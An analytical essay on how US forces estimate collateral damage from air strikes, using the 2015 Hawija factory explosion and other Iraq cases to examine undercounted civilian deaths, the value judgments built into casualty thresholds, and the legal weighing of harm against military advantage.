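The planners knew that the factory contained explosives. U.S. Army Central's *Informal AR 15-6 Investigation Findings and Recommendations* (2015) describes the site as an active bomb factory and weapons cache. Before the strike, the CIA, citing four human sources, had agreed that Islamic State probably used it. The agency had also noted the risk of collateral damage because a residential neighbourhood was next door.

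The planners did not know how much explosive was at the site. Central Command's chief of target development told the investigator that if staff know the quantity, the Pentagon's specialists in improvised bombs can help to estimate the blast. He considered further analysis impossible without a report of the quantity. A Dutch foreign ministry email from June 2015, cited by The Intercept (2022), put the amount at probably more than 18,060 kg. The released emails contain no sign that the planners had this figure before they attacked.

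#### What the strike did

The first bomb failed to explode. Another detonated about two seconds later, and the factory exploded. The explosion reached 400 feet from the target and significantly damaged buildings as far as 1,250 feet (about 380 m) away. The planners had expected to affect one shed, but the strike damaged or destroyed 680 buildings. U.S. Central Command's *CIVCAS at Al Hawijah ISIL VBIED Factory* (2015), an executive summary of the investigation, lists 136 buildings destroyed, 127 severely damaged, 154 moderately damaged and 263 lightly damaged.

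The chief of targets wrote in August, "This was a perfectly accurate CDE [collateral damage estimate] Call," but added that the details were "completely irrelevant in the face of what actually happened afterwards". Both statements can be true. The factory was full of explosives, but his staff may have correctly worked out what the bombs would do if nothing inside it exploded.

He also wrote that he had not thought it reasonable to assume there would be no collateral damage, given the type of target and how close the other buildings were. His account may be influenced by hindsight, but it suggests that the officer whose section produced the estimate of zero did not regard zero as a forecast of the strike's results.

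#### Whether anyone could have predicted the explosion

The chief of targets thought secondary effects were nearly impossible to estimate without knowing the amount and type of explosive. Sarah Holewinski Yager of Human Rights Watch disagreed in part. She told The Intercept that planners may not be able to determine the effects exactly, but can tell that explosives are present and roughly how large an explosion might be.

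Physics partly supports her view. The distance at which a blast reaches a given pressure grows roughly with the cube root of the weight of explosive, so a large error in the weight produces a much smaller error in the distance. Someone who guessed only an eighth of the true weight at Hawija would still have estimated half the true distance, or 625 feet instead of 1,250, and there was housing about 500 feet north of the factory. This scaling assumes that everything explodes together, which planners can't count on, but even a poor guess could have shown that the houses were at risk.

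The likelihood of a large explosion is harder to judge. The Army investigator reviewed damage assessments from 13 other recent strikes on bomb factories and found no collateral damage that would have led planners to expect a devastating secondary explosion. He concluded that the attack was proportionate and not "expected to cause" any civilian casualties.

Thirteen strikes are too few to support much confidence. Even if one in five strikes on such factories caused a disaster, there would still be about a 5 percent chance of seeing none in 13 strikes. Some of the 13 took place after Hawija, so its planners could not have relied on them.

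An estimate of zero deaths can be right for nearly every strike and still be far too low on average. Suppose that one such strike in 14 kills 70 people and the rest kill nobody. The average is then five deaths per strike. The real rate is unknown.

The investigator found the methodology sound but recommended assuming in future that attacks on bomb factories will cause secondary explosions "to some degree". The Joint Chiefs of Staff issued the next edition of the methodology that December, six months after the strike, and it still excluded secondary explosions.

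#### What the Dutch commission concluded

The Dutch public learned only in 2019 that its air force had carried out the attack. The government then set up a commission under a former justice minister, Winnie Sorgdrager, which reported in January 2025 and restated its main conclusions in an addendum a year later (Commissie van Onderzoek Wapeninzet Hawija, 2026). It found that intelligence services had failed to notice the large quantity of explosives in the factory, and that at least 70 civilians died as a result. This fits the American file, in which staff knew about the explosives but not the amount.

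The commission also found that Dutch and American personnel should have known that people lived as well as worked in the industrial district. Its population was larger than usual because displaced people had moved in. Some of the dead had fled there from other parts of the country, according to DutchNews' *Defence minister misinformed parliament on bombing of Hawija* (2025).

Even without the secondary explosion, a night-time estimate of zero would have been implausible because families slept in the district, which did not simply empty when the workshops closed. The commission praised the Dutch officers for moving the attack from 9 p.m. to midnight, but the later hour would have helped only people who left the district at night.

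The commission concluded that the American commander responsible for the decision had knowingly taken a risk. The intelligence was limited and there was a residential area nearby, but he gave great weight to the deaths that the car bombs could cause.

The Dutch had their own check, which depended partly on the American estimate. In its main report, the Commissie van Onderzoek Wapeninzet Hawija (2025) describes the "red card holders", Dutch officers at the air operations centre in Qatar who could refuse a mission. They could accept strikes rated up to "5 Low" on their own authority, but had to either refuse a "5 High" strike or call their superiors.

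At the time of the strike, these officers had no lawyer or military intelligence expert with them. Denmark had sent both from the start of its deployment, and a Danish officer told the commission that when the Danes refused a mission, it was usually because their intelligence expert doubted the quality of the information. Such an expert might have asked how much explosive was in the factory. The red card holders had less reason to ask, because the "5 Low" result had already placed the strike within their authority.

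#### How many people the strike killed and injured

The counts for Hawija differ because investigators used different evidence.

| Source | Main evidence | Civilian deaths |
|---|---|---|
| U.S. Central Command | Aerial imagery and news reports | Probable, with press claims of 70 to 74 |
| Commissie van Onderzoek Wapeninzet Hawija | Archives, video and interviews | At least 70 |
| PAX | Interviews and visits in Hawija | At least 85 |

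The first coalition inquiry noted that early press reports did not separate fighters from civilians. Its video showed no individual casualties, so the inquiry inferred casualties from the size of the blast and the damage to homes. PAX and its partners interviewed 119 people directly affected by the strike and 40 other informants. The interviewers could learn about people under the rubble whom no aircraft could film, but they had to rely on memories six or seven years old.

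The gap is wider for property. The Americans counted 680 buildings from the air, while the research that The Intercept summarised found damage to 6,000 homes and 1,200 businesses. Imagery can miss cracked walls and broken windows, and researchers on the ground may use a broader definition of damage.

The same research found that the strike may have injured 500 people or more. Casualty estimates include the injured, so the figure to compare with the worksheet's estimate of zero is possibly close to 600, not 70 or 85.

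### Hidden civilians and old estimates

A strike in Mosul on 17 March 2017 set off a secondary explosion and killed people whom the planners had not seen. According to the *Executive Summary of the Investigation of the Alleged Civilian Casualty Incident* (2017) by CJTF-OIR, the coalition's headquarters, the target was two Islamic State snipers in a building. The strike killed both snipers, 101 civilians sheltering on the lower floors and four more next door. Another 36 people remained unaccounted for.

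The staff had chosen a 500-pound bomb containing 192 pounds of explosive, with a delay fuze, to limit collateral damage. WLRN (2017) reported that investigators found residues of explosives that Islamic State used and that the bomb did not contain. The crater was also in a different part of the building from where the bomb had entered. The coalition concluded that the bomb had set off explosives already in the building, which then collapsed.

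Before the attack, the staff considered what the Department of Defense called "historical civilian population reporting" for the area. Such reports are a poor guide during a battle, when families move to whichever building seems safest. A delay fuze could not make up for this, since it mainly protects people outside the building the bomb enters.

An estimate can also fail because it is out of date. Just Security describes another Dutch strike, on a building that intelligence had identified as temporary housing for Islamic State members and their families. Central Command had made the estimate seven weeks before the attack. By the time of the attack, the fighters appeared to have gone, and two other families were moving out to escape the bombing nearby. Nobody in the building survived. Checking the building again before the attack might have saved them, but more accurate radii or casualty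 factors would not have.

### Official rates and ground surveys

Gregory McNeal, who studies US targeting, reported official figures suggesting that estimates rarely failed. Fewer than 1 percent of planned strikes that went through the estimation methodology caused collateral damage. Mistaken identification accounted for 70 percent of these incidents and weapon malfunction for 22 percent. In the other 8 percent, a commander had knowingly accepted the harm as proportionate.

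If these figures are right, planned strikes seldom harmed civilians, and the harm they did cause was usually unexpected. More than nine in ten incidents resulted from misidentified targets or faulty weapons, and the worksheet includes neither. The methodology may therefore be good at identifying harm from a bomb that works as intended against the right target, while most of the remaining harm has other causes.

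Reporters who visited strike sites found that a much higher share of strikes had killed civilians. In *The Uncounted* (2017), Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal of The New York Times Magazine surveyed 103 coalition air strikes in three areas of northern Iraq. They interviewed residents, examined the damage and gave the coordinates to the coalition to check against its records. One strike in five had killed civilians, 31 times the rate of one in 157 given by the coalition's count at the time. In about half of the strikes that killed civilians, the reporters could find no Islamic State target nearby.

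The two rates cover different sets of strikes. Khan and Gopal's three areas had seen intense bombing and were not a random sample of Iraq, so "one in five" may not hold for the whole campaign. McNeal's figure covers planned strikes in earlier wars, while many strikes in Iraq supported troops in combat. But these differences alone seem unlikely to explain a factor of 31. Part of the gap must come from deaths the coalition had not counted.

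In 2021 The New York Times published 5,400 pages of the military's confidential reviews of civilian casualty claims, including the Hawija file. Khan also visited many of the places named in them. At those sites, misidentification was a major factor in 17 percent of incidents but accounted for nearly a third of the deaths and injuries. Both figures are well below McNeal's 70 percent, probably in part because Khan also found deaths near correctly identified targets, which the military could easily have missed from the air.

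#### What counts as a confirmed death

Under a Pentagon instruction of December 2023, assessors decide whether US operations more likely than not harmed civilians. The standard is undemanding, but the answer depends on the evidence they examine. An assessor who has only cockpit video may see a roof collapse but no people, and so miss casualties whom neighbours could have named.

Airwars cites an internal review of another strike near Hawija, this one on a weapons assembly area. Surveillance images showed "unidentified and unexpected personnel" near the detonations. After studying the weapon's video, the military judged the possible casualties "not credible". Airwars found no local reports of civilian harm either, so the military may well have been right. But in official totals, a case like this looks the same as one in which investigators established that nobody was hurt.

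Groups outside the military have the opposite difficulty. For the large Hawija explosion, Airwars started with local and international news reports from 3 June 2015 and added information as it emerged, including the Dutch journalists' findings four years later. This approach can find deaths that were not visible from the air, but several local reports may describe the same deaths, and fighters may be reported as civilians. It also works badly where people are too afraid to report deaths.

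### Using results to correct the method

The Joint Staff briefing places collateral damage assessment in the last phase of the targeting cycle, after the strike. According to the Commissie van Onderzoek Wapeninzet Hawija, a battle damage assessment should establish whether the attack affected the target and by how much, whether it achieved the commander's aims, and whether there was collateral damage to report. It should also show how good the intelligence was and what planners can learn for future targets.

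To correct the methodology, someone has to keep the original worksheet, find out what happened to the people in the hazard area, and trace the difference between the estimate and the outcome to a particular input. Reviewers can seldom learn much from one strike, because chance alone can put the result well above or below a sound estimate.

Patterns appear only across many strikes. Suppose the worksheets for 100 strikes add up to 200 casualties, but investigators find 320. The right correction depends on where the other 120 came from:

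- If 100 of them came from one exploding ammunition store, the tables may be nearly right, and the exclusion of secondary explosions is the main problem.
- If investigators keep finding more people at home than the worksheets assumed, the population densities are too low.
- If the number of people was right but more of them were hurt, the casualty factor of 0.25 is probably too low.

The review also has to include strikes that nobody complained about. If investigators visit only the sites of alleged deaths, they will miss unreported harm and will not learn how often the estimate was too high. Overestimates matter to commanders too, because they can rule out a strike that would have hurt no one.

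This kind of checking seems to have been rare, judging by Marc Garlasco's criticism of cut-off values. McNerney and colleagues concluded in a 2022 review for the RAND Corporation that the Pentagon was not adequately organised, trained or equipped to deal with civilian harm.

Evidence of what a strike did can easily be mislaid, as the Dutch handling of Hawija shows. A Dutch F-16 filmed the ruins the morning after the strike, but the defence ministry told the commission that the recording had been overwritten a day later because it was not worth keeping. In March 2025, two months after the commission had reported, the ministry found the recording at an air base. According to Just Security, it showed that the blast had "completely wiped out" the industrial area.

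The Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Brief van de Minister van Defensie* (2026), a letter to parliament, reports that a separate inquiry found no sign that anyone had hidden the video on purpose. The inquiry blamed misunderstandings, staff changes and poor archiving. According to the letter, the Americans had sharper drone footage within days, so the lost video probably mattered more to the later inquiry than to the officers of 2015.

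Those officers did have early signs of the outcome. The commander of the Dutch detachment told the Commissie van Onderzoek Wapeninzet Hawija that he thought of civilian casualties as soon as he saw the video of the attack, and he told colleagues in The Hague. But he left this suspicion out of the after-action report, which prosecutors use to decide whether to investigate, and the commission concluded that he should have included it.

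### Fewer people to do the checking

The Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which the Pentagon set up in 2023, was the US office best placed to compare estimates with the actual effects of strikes. The Pentagon has since cut it to nine people. Turse reported that the Pentagon had also scrapped a database of civilian harm records. Officials said the remaining staff could not investigate major incidents such as the strike on the school in Minab. Wes Bryant, who led the center's assessments of civilian harm before losing his job, said it now had little or no influence on operations or visibility into them.

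Losing the database may do more lasting damage than losing staff. The Pentagon can hire new analysts, but they cannot look for patterns across hundreds of strikes if nobody has kept the records together. Individual commands may still hold their own files, but the Hawija video shows how hard it can be to find an existing file years later.

The center has been developing an AI assistant to speed up assessments, which could help its staff of nine. Software can translate local news reports, match them to strike logs by time and place, and flag cases that deserve a closer look, all of which takes analysts a long time. If the tool also let the staff review strikes that drew no complaints, it might produce better data than the old system did.

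At Hawija and in Khan and Gopal's survey, missing evidence was a bigger obstacle than slow paperwork, and people had to go to the sites and ask for it. An assistant that works only from the military's own video and reports would reach the same incomplete answers sooner. If its developers trained it on past decisions, it could also learn to treat "not credible" as the normal result for any death that a camera did not record.

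## Value choices built into the estimate

The people who designed the methodology had to decide how much error is acceptable, and whether it is worse to underestimate the danger to civilians or to overestimate it. They made these choices long before anyone proposed giving parts of the work to software. Better records of past strikes would show how often estimates are wrong, but would not settle either question.

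The estimate contains value judgments, even though it can look like the purely factual half of the proportionality test because it covers expected harm and not military advantage. Someone has already decided which risks to count and how large a risk must be before it matters. *The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting?* (2026), an article in the International Review of the Red Cross, traces the military's reliance on numbers to the Vietnam War and warns that computational models may displace the judgment the law requires.

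### The argument from inductive risk

Inductive risk is the chance of being wrong when accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. The philosopher Carl Hempel introduced the term in 1965, but Richard Rudner had published the best-known argument about it in 1953. Audi (1982) sets out Rudner's reasoning in *On the Moral Neutrality of Scientific Acceptance*. Scientists have to decide when the evidence is strong enough to accept or reject a hypothesis, and how strong it needs to be depends on how ethically bad a mistake would be. Scientists therefore make value judgments as part of their work. In Rudner's example, we would want to be very sure before accepting the hypothesis that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient.

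Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, extended the argument to earlier steps, such as choosing a method and classifying data. One of her examples is a study of whether dioxin, a pollutant, causes cancer in rats. Pathologists examined the same slides of rat liver in 1978, 1980 and 1990 and reported different numbers of tumours. The seven pathologists in 1990 resorted to majority voting. Pathologists cannot tell from the slides which of two mistakes is worse. Calling every borderline growth harmless will raise few false alarms but miss some cancers, and the public may get too little protection. Calling them all malignant will miss fewer cancers, but industry may pay for unnecessary regulation.

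A collateral damage estimate can be wrong in two ways. A false low result leads a commander to expect little harm from a strike that will hurt civilians. A false high result may lead the commander to send the aircrew in on a more dangerous heading, or to delay or cancel a strike that would have hurt no civilians. If the strike is delayed or cancelled, the surviving enemy may then kill people, including civilians. A stricter threshold produces fewer false lows but more false highs, and reducing both requires better information.

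Some philosophers reject Rudner's conclusion. Richard Jeffrey argued that scientists should only assign probabilities to hypotheses and leave the decision to whoever has to act. Isaac Levi distinguished accepting a hypothesis from acting on it. Audi agrees that the two are separate, since a scientist can accept that a drug is safe and still refuse to support its general use until there is more evidence. Henschen maintains in *How strong is the argument from inductive risk?* (2021) that Douglas and others have not refuted either objection.

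Both objections are weaker against the methodology than against science in general. Levi's objection depends on a gap between accepting a result and acting on it. That gap is small here because a low result ends the analysis and allows an attack under the stated restrictions, although the commander must still judge proportionality.

Jeffrey's objection works better as a proposal that analysts give the commander a probability for each possible number of casualties. Commanders could then decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable. But someone would still have to decide which injuries to count and whose presence to include. Rudner had also anticipated the objection and replied that settling on a probability is itself accepting a hypothesis.

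### Who chose what, and which way it errs

Six choices in the 2015 edition show how this works in practice.

| Choice | Who decides | Which way it errs |
|---|---|---|
| A 10 percent chance of serious injury at the edge of the area (Levels 1 to 3) | Joint Chiefs of Staff | Towards low results, compared with 1 percent |
| Error circles that cover 90 percent of cases | Joint Chiefs of Staff | Towards low results, compared with 99 percent |
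| Only two casualty factors, 1.0 and 0.25 | Joint Chiefs of Staff | Too high near the outer edge, possibly too low just beyond the halfway line |
| Civilians are indoors (Level 4) | Joint Chiefs of Staff | Too low when people are outside |
| No unpredictable passers-by | Joint Chiefs of Staff | Too low |
| The nearest or the weakest building sets the radius | The analyst | Too low if the nearest building is unusually strong, too high if the weakest is unusually weak |

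#### The 10 percent threshold

Weapons tests can show the distance at which the chance of a serious wound falls to 10 percent, but they can't determine whether planners should use 10 percent as the cutoff. The Joint Chiefs of Staff do not allow the methodology to be used for live-fire training because it allows more risk than they would accept there. Fragments are just as dangerous on a training range as in a war, so the difference must come from a judgment about how much risk the purpose justifies. For comparison, Douglas notes that US regulators set the acceptable lifetime cancer risk from some chemicals at one in a million.

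This choice goes a little beyond inductive risk, because someone would have to decide how much danger to accept even with perfect knowledge of every fragment.

A threshold of 1 percent would protect civilians better but would considerably constrain military operations. If fragments spread out evenly and the air did not slow them, the chance of being hit would fall from 10 percent to 1 percent at about 3.2 times the distance, so the hazard area would be about ten times as large. Air resistance makes the real difference smaller, but in a town even doubling the area would take in many more homes. Far more strikes would need delay fuzes, smaller weapons or a casualty estimate.

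The 10 percent threshold may therefore be defensible, but defending it means weighing danger to civilians against military need, much as proportionality requires a commander to do. The Joint Chiefs of Staff did this weighing a single time, and the result applies to every target.

The threshold also applies to each person separately. Suppose 50 people are standing in a market just outside the hazard area. If the bomb misses towards them by the full error allowance, each could have a nearly 10 percent chance of a serious wound, or almost five serious wounds on average. The collateral damage estimate would still be "low", and nobody would have to estimate casualties. Someone who cares mainly about total harm would want a longer radius for a crowd than for one person.

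#### The error circles

If the errors follow the same bell curve in every direction, a circle that covers 99 percent of them is only about 1.4 times as wide as one that covers 90 percent. In the command post example, the total error would rise from 10 m to about 14 m. The larger circle would cover most of the remaining misses, but where buildings stand close together, the extra 4 m can mean that a higher authority must approve the strike.

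#### People outdoors

The indoor assumption and the omission of passers-by both concern people planners cannot locate in advance. In the example, assuming everyone is indoors lets the analyst use a radius of 30 m instead of 60 m.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff require reasonable certainty before staff count a passer-by, but they set a lower standard for people in buildings. Analysts count residents from a table of typical densities, without knowing whether a particular family will be home on a given night. Staff could also enter the average number of people on a street at each hour, without predicting who will pass. Rudner's argument is about this kind of decision about how much evidence to require.

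There is a practical case for treating passers-by differently from people at home. A street can empty within seconds, and an aircrew watching it may be able to wait for a gap, whereas a family asleep in a house will probably still be there in an hour. The Joint Chiefs of Staff also want staff to look for gatherings and, when possible, time attacks to avoid them. This is a good reason to handle passers-by separately, but a weak one for leaving them out of the number the commander receives, particularly if nobody will be watching the street when the weapon lands.

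#### The nearest or the weakest building

At Level 4, analysts can base the radius on the nearest building or on the weakest one. The Joint Chiefs of Staff tell analysts to choose the method that best reflects the situation, taking into account the rules of engagement and current policy.

An analyst judging a wall from a blurred image is in much the same position as the pathologists with their slides. Someone who fears underestimating casualties will assume that the wall is weak, and someone who fears losing the target may assume that it is strong. Douglas discusses blinding, in which pathologists do not know which dose a rat received, as a way to keep people from seeing what they want to see. A targeting staff could do the same by having one analyst estimate casualties without knowing the cut-off value and another compare the estimate with it. Blinding could not work fully in the rat study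 because liver damage revealed the higher doses. Similarly, an analyst would probably guess how badly a commander wanted a target.

The training requirements for analysts are close to an acknowledgment that values shape the method. Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff task list, analysts must be able to explain why senior government leaders are more concerned about one form of collateral object than another, and how this concern shapes the facts and assumptions used in choosing weapons.

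### Moving the house by two metres

The command post example shows how much these choices can matter. The house is 16 m from the aimpoint, just beyond the 15 m halfway line, so its casualty factor is 0.25. This gives totals of 7 by day and 2 by night.

Now suppose the house is at 14 m and nothing else changes. It is in the inner half, so its factor becomes 1.0:

- **Day:** the house gives 1.2 × 3 × 1.0 = 3.6 and the shop still gives 6.0. The total is 9.6, which rounds up to 10.
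- **Night:** the house gives 1.2 × 6 × 1.0 = 7.2 and the shop is empty. The total rounds up to 8.

With the invented cut-off of 5, the original result was "5 Low, night attack only". Both totals now exceed the cut-off, so the result is "5 High" and the strike needs higher approval. The night estimate has quadrupled, although the people in the house are in only slightly more danger. An analyst could easily misplace a wall by two metres when marking it on an image.

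Changing the rules can have the same effect as moving the house. The house stays at 16 m in every row below except the second. The rows about a weaker house use an assumed radius of 34 m for its type of construction. The row about error circles is based on the assumption that the makers of the table added the total error to the warhead's reach.

| What changes | Halfway line | Factor for the house | Day | Night | Result with a cut-off of 5 |
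|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 15 m | 0.25 | 7 | 2 | 5 Low, night attack only |
| The house is at 14 m | 15 m | 1.0 | 10 | 8 | 5 High |
| Error circles cover 99 percent | 17 m | 1.0 | 10 | 8 | 5 High |
| The house is weaker than the shop, and the analyst uses the nearest building | 15 m | 0.25 | 7 | 2 | 5 Low, night attack only |
| The house is weaker than the shop, and the analyst uses the weakest building | 17 m | 1.0 | 10 | 8 | 5 High |
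| The analyst adds an average of two passers-by by day and one at night | 15 m | 0.25 | 9 | 3 | 5 Low, night attack only |
| The factor falls steadily from 1.0 at the aimpoint to 0 at 30 m | None | 0.47 | 6 | 4 | 5 Low, night attack only |

The last row shows that the jump comes from having only two factors. With a factor that falls linearly, the totals would be 6 and 4 whether the house was at 16 m or 14 m. A linear factor is not necessarily more accurate, and it would need a more exact measurement for each building, but a difference of two metres would no longer determine who may approve the strike.

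Most estimates are probably less sensitive to their assumptions than this one. If the house were 25 m away, neither the 99 percent circles nor the weaker walls would change its factor. But a commander who receives only the totals of 7 and 2 cannot tell whether they would change if a wall were two metres closer. The Joint Chiefs of Staff do not ask analysts to repeat the calculation with different assumptions, although this would take only a few minutes and would show the commander how much the totals depend on them.

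### Caution, consistency and secret tables

Many of the methodology's choices are deliberately cautious, and that caution rests on a value judgment that hurting civilians by mistake is worse than restricting a strike unnecessarily. The makers of the tables round the radii up and assume the least accurate guidance system, and analysts count everyone in the inner half as a casualty. Defenders of the methodology can fairly cite these choices to anyone who suspects the designers of ignoring civilians.

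Caution in one place also may not make up for an omission elsewhere. Rounding up a radius by a metre or two does little for pedestrians whom nobody counts. A reviewer would need the size of each allowance to judge whether the method is cautious overall, and those figures are in the secret tables. Suppose the makers of the table had calculated a radius of 27 m and rounded it up to 30 m. The rounding would move the halfway line from 13.5 m to 15 m, so the house at 14 m would get the higher factor instead of the lower one. An outsider cannot tell how often rounding changes a result in this way.

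Consistency is a stronger defence of fixed thresholds. The Joint Chiefs of Staff want every command to apply the method in the same way, and they require analysts who have made no estimates for 12 months to recertify. A team also reviews each training programme every two years. Fixed rules prevent an officer who badly wants to strike a target from deciding that a 20 percent chance of injury is acceptable for that strike. Setting the threshold anew for each strike would probably produce larger differences than the one between 14 m and 16 m, and they would be harder to notice.

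This benefit does not depend on publishing the tables, because analysts can all use the same secret numbers. But if the factor of 0.25 is too low for a common type of house, every analyst who follows the rules will underestimate the casualties in such houses.

Fixed rules are also easier to review than a judgment made under pressure. Anyone can read the 2015 thresholds and argue that 10 percent is too high. Military specialists can check the radii against new weapons tests. Defense Daily reported that the Pentagon says its process is rigorous and that it routinely updates the method with weapons and strike analysis.

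Evidence about how well this review works is less reassuring. Defense Daily's *U.S. Collateral Damage Estimation Process Could Benefit from Real-World Data* reports that a 2010 Joint Staff study called for checking the estimation tools against real-world data, and that a 2018 follow-on study did so again. Routine updates may have improved the weapons data without testing whether the casualty predictions were accurate.

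Douglas worries that when experts decide early how to handle such risks, the public's decision-makers never get to consider them. Secrecy makes this more likely. Legislators without access to the tables can debate whether 10 percent is acceptable, but not whether a particular radius meets that standard. They also cannot tell whether the unpublished 2021 edition kept the 2015 choices.

A good reason to keep the radii secret is that an enemy who knew them could place a headquarters just close enough to occupied homes to force a slow decision in Washington. But the thresholds, casualty factors and exclusions would be much less useful to an enemy without the radii, and the 2015 versions are already public. The Pentagon could publish the current versions and let cleared reviewers from outside the targeting staff check the tables. The public could then debate how much risk to civilians the method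 accepts, while the radii stayed secret.

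## Weighing the expected harm against the military advantage

The commander who wants to bomb the command post now has an estimate of 7 casualties by day and 2 by night, along with the value choices behind those figures. The commander must then decide whether that harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage the attack would bring. The worksheet has no column for that advantage, and nobody has found an agreed way to add one.

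### The boundary in the 2015 text

The Joint Chiefs of Staff describe the methodology as a way to help a commander evaluate proportionality. It supplies "essential information", which the commander combines with other factors and "sound judgment" to decide whether the gains warrant lethal force. They add that nothing in it "limits or increases the rights and obligations" of a commander under the law of war.

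The Joint Chiefs of Staff distinguish estimation from proportionality most clearly in an appendix on cyber operations and other "information-related capabilities". At the end of it, they write that the need to estimate collateral effects is "separate and distinct from proportionality analysis". No joint estimation method existed for these capabilities in 2015, so the Joint Chiefs asked commands to develop their own around the same five questions they use for bombs. Physical distance matters less in a network, where a computer a thousand miles away may be more exposed than one next door if fewer links separate it from the target.

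That sentence covers only information-related capabilities, and the chapters on bombs and artillery contain no statement as direct. But the same reasoning applies to those weapons, because a count of injured people, like a count of disabled servers, measures harm and not military advantage.

The sentence is slightly at odds with the five questions, one of which is whether the effects are excessive. The easiest way to reconcile the two is to read "separate" as a statement about duties, meaning that staff do not complete the legal analysis just by finishing the estimate.

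### Two versions of the fifth question

In their overview of the method, the Joint Chiefs of Staff ask in the fifth question whether the expected harm is excessive relative to the military advantage and whether the decision must be referred to a higher command. In the Level 5 instructions, they write that the casualty estimate answers the fourth and fifth questions, but they quote only the part of the fifth about referral.

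A critic could object that an analyst who works only from the Level 5 instructions might conclude that the last question is who approves the strike. The quick guide in a later appendix gives the same impression. Its flow chart runs from positive identification to the comparison with the cut-off value and then, if the result is high, to the approval process. It has no box for military advantage or excessive harm.

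However, the omission is weaker evidence than it seems. A few lines below the shortened question, the Joint Chiefs of Staff restate the rule against excessive harm and warn that ignoring it could violate the law of war. The shortened question is also the one a casualty estimate can answer. The drafters may simply have trimmed the question to fit the worksheet.

The text is poor evidence that anyone meant to replace the legal test with an approval rule, but better evidence of where the effort goes. It gives analysts tables, a worksheet and a threshold for estimating harm, while commanders get only a restatement of the rule for judging whether that harm is excessive. A busy staff will probably spend most of its time on the estimate.

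### Whether a low result settles the matter

The Joint Chiefs of Staff write that when the result is low, the methodology "supports engagement" under the stated restrictions. Neither a low result nor an estimate below the cut-off value is a legal clearance.

The distinction does not matter when there is no harm to weigh. Zając (2023), a philosopher who studies autonomous weapons, argues that an attack needs a proportionality analysis only if civilians or civilian objects are close enough to be harmed and precautions have not removed that possibility.

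Other low results still leave harm to weigh, such as a likely secondary explosion at an ammunition store or the casualties estimated on a "5 Low" worksheet.

Assessing proportionality last, as US forces do, may add to the temptation to skip the weighing. In June 2016, the ICRC and Université Laval brought about 20 military, academic and government experts to Quebec to discuss proportionality. Gisel's *The Principle of Proportionality in the Rules Governing the Conduct of Hostilities* reports the experts' observation that US staff assess proportionality after taking all feasible precautions, while some European forces assess it early and then repeatedly. Some experts thought the US sequence saved effort. Others feared that commanders would come to regard an attack as proportionate merely because they had taken every precaution.

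All of them agreed that proportionality must be assessed last, since precautions can reduce the military advantage as well as the expected harm. Attacking the command post at night cuts the casualty estimate from 7 to 2, but it also reduces the advantage if the officers sleep elsewhere. The worksheet would record only the lower casualty estimate.

### Why the weighing resists calculation

It helps to see what a calculation would need. Let H be the expected harm, V the value of destroying the target, p the chance that the attack succeeds, and k the number of casualties that one unit of value can justify. The attack would then be excessive if:

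H > k × p × V

The casualty estimate provides most of H, and weapons specialists can often estimate p, but nobody has a table for V or k. A planner needs only their product, k × V, which is the largest number of casualties that destroying the target would justify. If that number were 10 for the command post and the bomb had an even chance of success, the limit would be 5, and the day attack would be excessive. If the bomb were certain to succeed, the limit would be 10, and the same attack would be acceptable. Software would need a value for k × V to apply the rule.

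#### No common unit

Lawyers disagree about what belongs in V, and Gisel sets out several definitions. The ICRC's 1987 commentary on the Protocol limits military advantage to gaining ground and destroying or weakening enemy forces. A Harvard manual on air and missile warfare includes anything that directly helps friendly operations or hinders the enemy's. The US Law of War Manual also counts the security of the attacking force and the diversion of enemy resources. Lawyers agree more about what to leave out, such as purely political or economic gains. The British manual requires an advantage to be "identifiable and quantifiable", but this does not settle which units to use.

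Comparing different kinds of harm raises a milder version of the same problem. The Quebec experts agreed that civilian lives count for more than civilian property, and that any commander would destroy 30 shops to spare 10 people. They disagreed about whether property damage could ever outweigh one life. This question does not arise in the casualty worksheet, because it leaves out property.

Philosophers call values incommensurable when no common scale can measure them. Zając doubts that comparisons between such values have exact answers. Someone who thought it acceptable to make seven families homeless to save a life, but not eight, would seem mad to most people.

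Even measuring harm and advantage in the same unit would not produce a precise rule. When an attack protects soldiers, for example, both can be counted in lives. The philosopher Thomas Hurka, whom Zając quotes, would weigh soldiers' lives against those of enemy civilians at roughly one to one, but he denies that killing 101 civilians to save 100 soldiers is necessarily disproportionate. Commanders also can seldom say how many lives an attack will save.

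#### The wider operation

The value of a target depends on the attacker's plans. In an example from Zając, a single tank may matter little unless it blocks the road a major offensive is about to use. If the commander had chosen another road, destroying the same tank beside the same houses would be worth much less. An analyst cannot see this difference in value in an image of the tank.

In 1944, the Allies bombed bridges, fuel dumps and airfields in the Pas de Calais, mainly to convince the Germans that the invasion would come there and not in Normandy. Judged on its own, each raid would seem to have achieved little. Partly to cover such cases, ten states, including Britain, France and Germany, declared when ratifying the Protocol that they would judge military advantage by the attack "as a whole".

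It is unclear how large the whole can be. If it is the entire campaign, almost any harm to civilians will look small beside the military advantage. EJIL: Talk!'s *Joint Symposium* takes the narrower view that the rule weighs the harm expected from a specific attack. The ICRC has argued for measuring harm and advantage on the same scale, so that a planner who counts the benefit of 20 raids must also count the harm from all 20. This seems the fairest solution, but a procedure that produces one estimate per target does not provide the total harm.

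The right scale may also depend on who is deciding. Bohrer and Osiel argue that judgments of proportionality necessarily differ between the tactical, operational and strategic levels of war. A sergeant may know only that a tank is firing at the platoon, while a general knows what is coming the next day.

Civilian harm can also reduce the military advantage. In a counter-insurgency, people who have lost relatives may stop giving the attacker information about the enemy. A commander who ignored this would overestimate the advantage, V, but there is no settled rule for subtracting this effect.

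#### No fixed ratio

One of the Quebec experts recalled that the Dutch lawyer Frits Kalshoven suggested the word "excessive" for the treaty when states wanted an alternative to "proportionate", and that they kept it without much discussion.

Military manuals mostly illustrate the proportionality rule with easy cases. Canada's permits an air strike on an ammunition dump with a farmer ploughing beside it, and Burundi's prohibits bombarding a village to target a single sniper. These examples cover the extremes but give no guidance on the cases in between.

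Legal decisions give little guidance on how much harm is excessive. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia tried the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić on charges that included the shelling of a football match. The judges held that attacking a crowd of about 200 people, including many children, would clearly be expected to cause excessive harm, even though a significant number of soldiers were present. By contrast, German prosecutors examining an air strike on fuel tankers in Afghanistan concluded that dozens of expected civilian casualties would not have been out of proportion to destroying the tankers and killing senior Taliban. Neither decision gives a figure for the military advantage, so nobody can derive a ratio from them.

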